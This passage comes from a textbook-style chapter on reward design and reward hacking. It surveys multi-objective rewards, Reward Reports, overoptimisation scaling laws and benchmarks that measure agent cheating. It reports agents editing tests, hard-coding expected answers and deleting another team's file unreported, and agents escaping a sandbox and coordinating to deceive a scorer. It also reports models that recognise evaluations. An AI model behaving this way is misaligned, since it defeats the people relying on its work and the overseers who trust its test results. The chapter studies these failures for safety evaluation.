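Even one person with clear preferences may want things that conflict. Mannion, Heintz and colleagues, in *Multi-Objective Decision Making for Trustworthy AI*, call the European Commission's seven requirements "in essence incommensurable", meaning they have no common unit. Developers often add them into a single score anyway. Mannion and colleagues ask whether a self-driving car that hits street furniture should lose 10 points, 100 or a million. The hospital had the same difficulty setting its penalty for a spill.

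One recommendation is to give an agent a list of separate rewards, such as [cost, emissions, noise, safety]. If one policy is better on every item, the choice is easy. Otherwise, people have to decide which trade-off they prefer.

A weighted sum can miss good compromises. Suppose the hospital scores three policies for night deliveries:

| Policy | Speed | Quietness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fast | 10 | 0 |
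| Slow | 0 | 10 |
| Moderate | 4 | 4 |

If the weights add up to 1, the moderate policy scores 4, while at least one of the fast and slow policies scores 5 or more. So no choice of weights selects the moderate policy, even if staff and patients all prefer it. Alternating between fast and slow would average 5 on both measures, but patients would be woken every other night. Mannion and colleagues therefore distinguish between judging each outcome separately, which they recommend for medical treatment, and judging the average over many decisions, which may suit questions of fairness.

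*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) adds that separate rewards make decisions easier to explain and change. An agent could learn a range of policies with different trade-offs, and people could choose one, review the results and switch to another without retraining the agent. The engineers who design a system are rarely ethicists or lawyers, and they may not bear the consequences of its choices.

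Supporters of a single reward, including Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, reply that one number can represent many goals. A system must act, so it has to trade its goals off somehow. Even a cart that waits in the pharmacy for further instructions is trading speed for caution. A single reward also doesn't have to be a weighted sum. The hospital could give the cart one point for each night on which both scores reach 3, and the moderate policy would then earn the most reward.

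Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, prove exactly when a single reward is enough. Under their assumptions about how goals and rewards work, preferences must satisfy five conditions:

- *Completeness:* any two options can be compared.
- *Transitivity:* preferences do not go round in a circle.
- *Independence:* mixing both options with the same chance of a third outcome does not reverse the preference.
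- *Continuity:* if one option is better than a second and the second is better than a third, some mixture of the best and worst is exactly as good as the one in between.
- *Temporal indifference:* adding the same step to the start of two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a fixed discount.

A limit on average harm can break the independence condition. Suppose the hospital wants the fastest deliveries that spill on no more than 5% of scheduled trips. The cart spills on 10% of trips using the ramp, so the hospital prefers the corridor. If a faulty door cancels half of all trips at random, whichever route the cart would have taken, using the ramp leads to spills on only 5% of scheduled trips. The hospital then prefers the ramp. No single reward that assigns a fixed value to each outcome can produce this reversal.

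An engineer who replaces a limit on a rate with a penalty has changed the requirement. A supporter of single rewards could fairly object that the hospital's rule is the problem, since every trip up the ramp is as dangerous as before, but safety standards often limit rates, such as catastrophic failures per flight hour in aviation. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion. Having many goals does not by itself rule out a single reward, but a constrained goal may require an agent to vary its actions at random, which maximizing a single reward never requires.

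A group's majority preferences can be circular even when every voter's preferences are consistent. In Conitzer and colleagues' example of 23 voters, majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Any single reward for the group has to conflict with at least one of those majorities.

A system that must act does therefore have to make trade-offs, but this does not show that one reward can express every reasonable goal. The argument is even weaker when applied to evaluation. An agent may have to combine speed and safety to choose a route, but a regulator can look at the two results separately and notice when one improves while the other gets worse.

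### Reward Reports

Some effects of an RL system appear only after people start using it, so they are hard to include in any score. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a document that developers update throughout a system's life. Its six sections cover basic details, the purpose of the optimisation, the people and institutions affected, the technical implementation, evaluation and maintenance. A changelog records what the developers changed and why.

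The proposal distinguishes three kinds of feedback, which *Designing societally beneficial reinforcement learning systems* (Lambert, Snoswell and colleagues, 2022) illustrates with a thermostat. Control feedback occurs when the thermostat turns on the heating because the room is cold. Behavioural feedback occurs when it learns from past temperatures to heat more aggressively in winter. Exogenous feedback is a change in the surroundings, such as residents wearing lighter clothes because the house is warmer. Similarly, a news recommender rewarded for clicks may lead editors to write more sensational headlines. The reward does not account for this harm, and a test on old articles would not reveal it.

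Existing documents such as model cards describe a trained model at one point in time. Gilbert and colleagues, with the developers' help, compiled a report on Meta's BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that had a 175-billion-parameter language model and collected feedback from its users. The report raises questions about both the organisation and the chatbot that could not be answered with an accuracy score, such as how often Meta would retrain the model, which outputs would make the company take it offline, and who could veto its public use.

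In a Reward Report, developers also explain how they combined several goals into one reward and which important measures they left out. The makers of the college admissions chatbot would have to explain why their reward did not measure results for low-income students separately, and could name those students' representatives as entitled to demand an audit. But the template doesn't set a minimum standard, and a developer could answer every question honestly without improving the advice those students receive.

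## Reward hacking and the measurement of cheating

A reward is usually only a proxy for what people want, whether it comes from raters or from an engineer. In reward hacking, an agent earns a high measured reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. For example, a delivery cart rewarded for scanning the barcode at a ward door might scan it and leave without unloading.

### When a proxy can go wrong

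Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. A proxy is *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π).

A proxy reward can be hacked if some change of policy raises the proxy return while lowering the true return. If no such change exists, developers can increase the proxy return by any method without lowering the true return.

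Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. If the robot earns a point only for the attic, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns more than cleaning the other two rooms. If it earns one point each for the attic and the bedroom, the proxy is unhackable, as long as the robot always makes the same choice about each room.

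Letting the robot choose at random changes that. Suppose it cleans the kitchen every day and the attic on a random half of days. On average, the owner gets 1.5 clean rooms a day and the robot gets a reward of 0.5. If the robot switches to cleaning only the attic every day, its reward doubles, but the owner gets only one clean room a day.

Skalse and colleagues prove that almost every proxy reward can be hacked. When an agent may use any policy, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return.

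The reason is that returns are linear. A policy's return can be written as

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) F(s, a),

where R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and F(s, a) is how often the policy is expected to do so, with later visits discounted. Each reward function therefore has a direction in which a change in these frequencies raises the return fastest. If the proxy and the true reward have different directions, some small step goes partly along the proxy's direction and partly against the true one. A policy that gives every action some probability can take a small step in any direction the environment allows, so this harmful step is always available.

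For any finite set of policies in which at least two behave differently, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. Considering only policies that score nearly as well as possible on the proxy does not guarantee this, because those policies can still be varied in small steps.

The definition is very strict because it treats a tiny loss the same as a disastrous one and counts policy changes that training would never find. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking" and cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who built proxies for nine settings and found reward hacking in five. Developers therefore can't use the theorem to predict whether a particular proxy will cause trouble. It does show that looking for a perfectly safe proxy is nearly hopeless, and Skalse and colleagues recommend checking the trained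 policy before release instead of trusting the reward.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking using a base policy, such as typical human driving, and a proxy that is correlated with the true reward under that policy. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces a policy whose true return is lower than the base policy's. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues. The definition is also easier to apply, since a hospital could compare a new cart with its present one, though the hospital would still need some way to measure the true return.

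### How far to optimise

Measuring a chatbot's true return requires asking people to judge its answers repeatedly during training. To avoid that expense, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of the labels to train smaller proxy reward models. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

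They optimised in two ways. One was RL, and the other was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one with the highest score. They measured the distance from the original language model as d = √KL, using the same KL as the penalty in RLHF. For best-of-n,

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n,

so choosing among 1,000 answers gives a d of about 2.4.

With both methods, the gold score rose at first and then fell while the proxy score went on rising. Gao and colleagues call this over-optimisation. Two formulas fitted the gold score:

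best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

RL: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

The original model scores 0, and α and β depend on the proxy. In the best-of-n formula, α is the rate of improvement at the start and β determines how soon the proxy's errors take over. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the numbers are:

| Distance d | Gain, αd | Loss, βd² | Gold score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
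| 8 | 8 | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 12 | 12 | 14.4 | −2.4 |

The score peaks at d = α/2β = 5, where over-optimisation starts, and returns to zero at d = 10, where no improvement remains. Under the definition in *Correlated Proxies*, with the original model as the base policy, reward hacking starts only beyond 10. A developer who stopped at 8 would have lost more than a third of the best possible gain without reward hacking under this definition.

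These coefficients are chosen for easy arithmetic. Reaching d = 5 by best-of-n would take about 200 billion answers to each prompt, but the experiments stopped at 60,000, where d is about 3.2. With the same coefficients, the RL formula peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), which for α = 1 is over 8,000 when β = 0.1 but only 2.7 when β = 0.5. RL also moves much further from the original model for the same improvement, so d can't be used to compare the two methods.

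Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to 1,000 answers, before running the experiment with 60,000, and the formula predicted the results. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its score peaked at almost the same distance.

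In these experiments the KL penalty worked no better than stopping training early. It raised the proxy score at a given KL distance but not the gold score. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Part of the gap between proxy and gold scores is ordinary noise. If the proxy score is the true quality X plus an independent error Z, and both follow bell curves with an average of zero, then an answer with proxy score x has an expected true quality of

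x · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

When quality and error vary equally, half of any apparent improvement is luck. Expected quality still increases with x, so this kind of noise can explain disappointing gains but not a decline. The decline requires a different kind of error, such as the proxy consistently overrating a certain type of answer.

The gold model is itself a reward model and labelled every pair without the inconsistency of human raters, so Gao and colleagues measured how well one network stands in for another. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Rafailov and colleagues found the same general rise and fall in methods that train directly on preferences without a reward model. It also points out that Gao and colleagues' experiments did not produce an explicit law for the amount of preference data, which a developer would need to decide how many ratings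 to buy.

Outside such experiments, a developer has no gold curve and sees only the proxy score rise. Coding agents are easier to study because their proxy is often a set of automated tests, which evaluators can change.

### Tests that no honest program can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) alters the tests in existing programming tasks so that they contradict the written specification. If a function should return 4, for example, a test might require 5. In another version, the tests require both 4 and 5. The agent is told that the specification takes priority, so it can pass only by disobeying its instructions, and the pass rate is therefore the cheating rate.

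A language model wrote the altered tests, and some of its changes did not make the task impossible. For tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software repairs, the team ran the known correct solution and an empty one against the new tests and discarded the task if either passed. This removed 8.8% of the tasks with one altered answer and 3.4% of those with contradictory tests. The shorter problems from LiveCodeBench had no standard solutions, so they were not checked this way.

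GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, cheated on 76% of the SWE-bench tasks in which one answer had been altered, but on only 2.9% of the equivalent LiveCodeBench problems. Some agents edited the tests, although the instructions prohibited this. Others wrote code that recognised the test and returned the expected answer, counted how often the test had called a function, or redefined "equals" so that every comparison came out true.

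The rate changed greatly with the conditions:

| Change | Tasks | Effect on cheating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tell the agent to stop and report faulty tests | LiveCodeBench, contradictory tests | GPT-5 fell from 92% to 1% |
| Let the agent hand the task to a person | SWE-bench, contradictory tests | GPT-5 fell from 54% to 9%, and o3 from 49% to 12% |
| Allow several attempts, with feedback | SWE-bench, contradictory tests | average rose from 33% to 38% |
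| Hide the tests | SWE-bench | successful cheating fell to almost zero |

Hiding the tests also made agents worse at the original, possible tasks. Read-only access to the tests preserved their performance, and it reduced cheating most in models such as Claude Opus 4.1 that mainly cheated by editing tests. Giving agents the option to hand over the task reduced cheating much less for Claude Opus 4.1 than for the OpenAI models.

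The fall from 92% to 1% is partly due to a change in what the agent was asked to do. The loosest instructions told it to follow the specification and pass all the tests, but it could not do both. An agent that passed the tests was still following one of the two instructions, and some programmers would have done the same. The strictest instructions removed this excuse, so cheating under them is much better evidence of a fault in the agent.

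ImpossibleBench has an unusually clean measure of cheating. An agent can't pass its tasks honestly, so nobody has to judge whether a passing solution is honest. But it counts only successful cheats, so an agent that tries to fool the tests and fails gets the same score as one that never tries. A more skilful model could therefore have a higher cheating rate without being more willing to cheat. The tasks also differ from everyday work, which usually offers an honest way to succeed.

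*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks that can be done honestly but offer shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. According to its abstract, models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder variants. Simple changes that closed off shortcuts reduced cheating by 5.7 percentage points (87.7%), from about 6.5% to 0.8%, without reducing task success. A low cheating rate may therefore reflect easy tasks or a well-guarded environment as well as an honest model.

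### Gray Swan's cheating rate

The most current comparison is Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026. Its reward-hacking test covers 20 models. For each of 25 scenarios, Gray Swan calculates the share of runs in which the agent cheated, and then averages the shares:

H = (1/25) Σₛ (runs of scenario s with cheating / all runs of scenario s).

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios come from 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scorer, reaches the goal in a way that undermines it, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. In one scenario, an agent had to free space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

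| Model | Cheating rate |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The difference between the top and the bottom is far too large to be chance, but smaller differences are less certain. Claude Opus 5.5 has a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%, and Gemini 4 Neon's estimate of 8.0% has its own interval, so their order could change in another round of tests.

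An agent that always cheats in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others has the same average cheating rate, 4%, as an agent that cheats on 4% of runs in every scenario. The average also gives a deleted file and a harmless shortcut the same weight, so a buyer needs the results for each scenario as well.

Gray Swan's researchers wrote the 25 scenarios rather than drawing them at random from office work, so the rate does not predict how often an agent will cheat in an office. A different 25 could produce different rates and perhaps a different order. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private to keep them out of training data, but this also prevents outsiders from checking whether each supposed cheat is actually cheating. Faisal adds that Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

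### Finding the cheats

When tasks can be solved honestly, someone has to decide which runs involved cheating. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three ways to do this for programming tasks: running extra tests the agent never saw, detecting edits to the test files, and asking a language model to judge. The judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and the extra tests added little. Ambiguous cases are harder because people may disagree about whether a shortcut was allowed.

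NIST used software to search old test records for cheating and had people confirm each case it found. These reviewers checked only the runs the software flagged, so they couldn't find cheats it had missed. NIST therefore describes its counts as what the software detected, not as a final verdict on any model.

Asking an agent whether it cheated is not a good substitute for checking its behaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it had found cheating in all its capability evaluations. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, five leading models took prohibited shortcuts in AISI's cybersecurity tests, and when AISI asked them afterwards, they called their behaviour wrong less than half the time.

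Undetected cheating also distorts measures of ability. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity challenges and audited every run. Under normal instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. Many had searched the internet for published solutions or read the answer from the test's files. An earlier NIST audit had found cheating in only 0.3% of records from Cybench, a set of similar challenges. The two figures come from different models and measure different things, but most people would probably have ignored the problem if they had seen only the NIST result.

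Kouremetis then told the models not to cheat, and finally listed the prohibited methods and threatened automatic failure. The propensity to cheat fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. The remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the test's infrastructure. The warnings seemed to increase cheating in four models, but this result is weak because the 1,518 runs include only one for each combination of model, challenge and set of instructions. Each model's rate under a given set of instructions therefore rests on 23 runs, and one extra cheat raises it by more than four percentage points.

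Agents can also cheat more when they work together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six models. In a group where agents could see one another's work, 33% cheated in the first round, before there was any work to see. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected". On a new problem, without seeing teammates' work, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not seen one.

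A tester who runs each agent alone would miss this. The risk also extends beyond experiments. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents, which should have had no contact with one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

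### Agents that suspect a test

All these rates come from tests, which models increasingly recognise. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), AISI reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

Suppose an agent never cheats when it suspects a test and cheats on half of its other tasks. If it suspects a test in 96% of test runs but in only 10% of its real tasks, its measured cheating rate is 2%, while it cheats on 45% of its real tasks.

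This is an extreme case. A model may consider whether it is in a test without believing that it is, and even if it believes so, it may not change its behaviour. Tests could also overstate cheating, because an agent that thinks its surroundings are artificial may see no harm in it. Still, AISI's figure shows that testers can no longer assume that a model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere. They would have to check, for example by making the same task look more or less like a test and comparing the rates of cheating.

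### Training against the measure

Publishing a cheating rate gives developers a reason to lower it, and the rate then becomes a proxy that they optimise. Choosing between versions of a model by their scores can lower the published rate without reducing cheating. Suppose a company has 20 versions that each have a true cheating rate of 4%, and tests each on 100 independent runs. There is an 84% chance that at least one version will score 1% or lower. If the company releases that version and advertises its score, it has done best-of-n sampling on its own test, and the model still cheats on 4% of runs.

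Training on the test's scenarios has a stronger effect, because a model may learn to avoid only the behaviour that the test detects. For example, Kutasov and colleagues found that training on cases similar to their fictional dilemmas improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Thaman's results fit the same pattern, and the abstract suggests that current training suppresses cheating only while an honest solution remains feasible.

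But training can also generalise. When Kutasov and colleagues instead trained models to give advice about such dilemmas, the audit results improved too. They also improved after training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why, and on stories about AIs that behave well. None of this material closely resembled the test, so the model can't have improved just by memorising the right response to each scenario. OpenAI's experiments on beneficial traits bear more directly on cheating, since the training also improved scores on tests of reward hacking.

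Faisal describes research that Anthropic published in August 2026, in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. If a model can learn from a few tasks that cheating is acceptable in general, it can plausibly also learn the opposite. The successful experiments seem to have taught models reasons and character more than a list of forbidden actions, though nobody has shown that this works for every kind of cheating.

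This evidence shows that training can teach a model more than how to pass the test, but it does not justify trusting a low score on a test that the developer has trained on. The audits in these experiments were also tests, which a model might recognise. Evaluators can reduce the problem by keeping some scenarios out of both training and the choice between versions, and by looking at agents in real use. *Loss of Oversight*, an AISI report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, lists monitoring during operation and investigation after incidents alongside audits before release. But when Zhong and colleagues had language models look for cheating in the ImpossibleBench records, the monitors caught 86–89% of it on the short LiveCodeBench problems and only 42–65% on the larger SWE-bench tasks, which are closer to real work.
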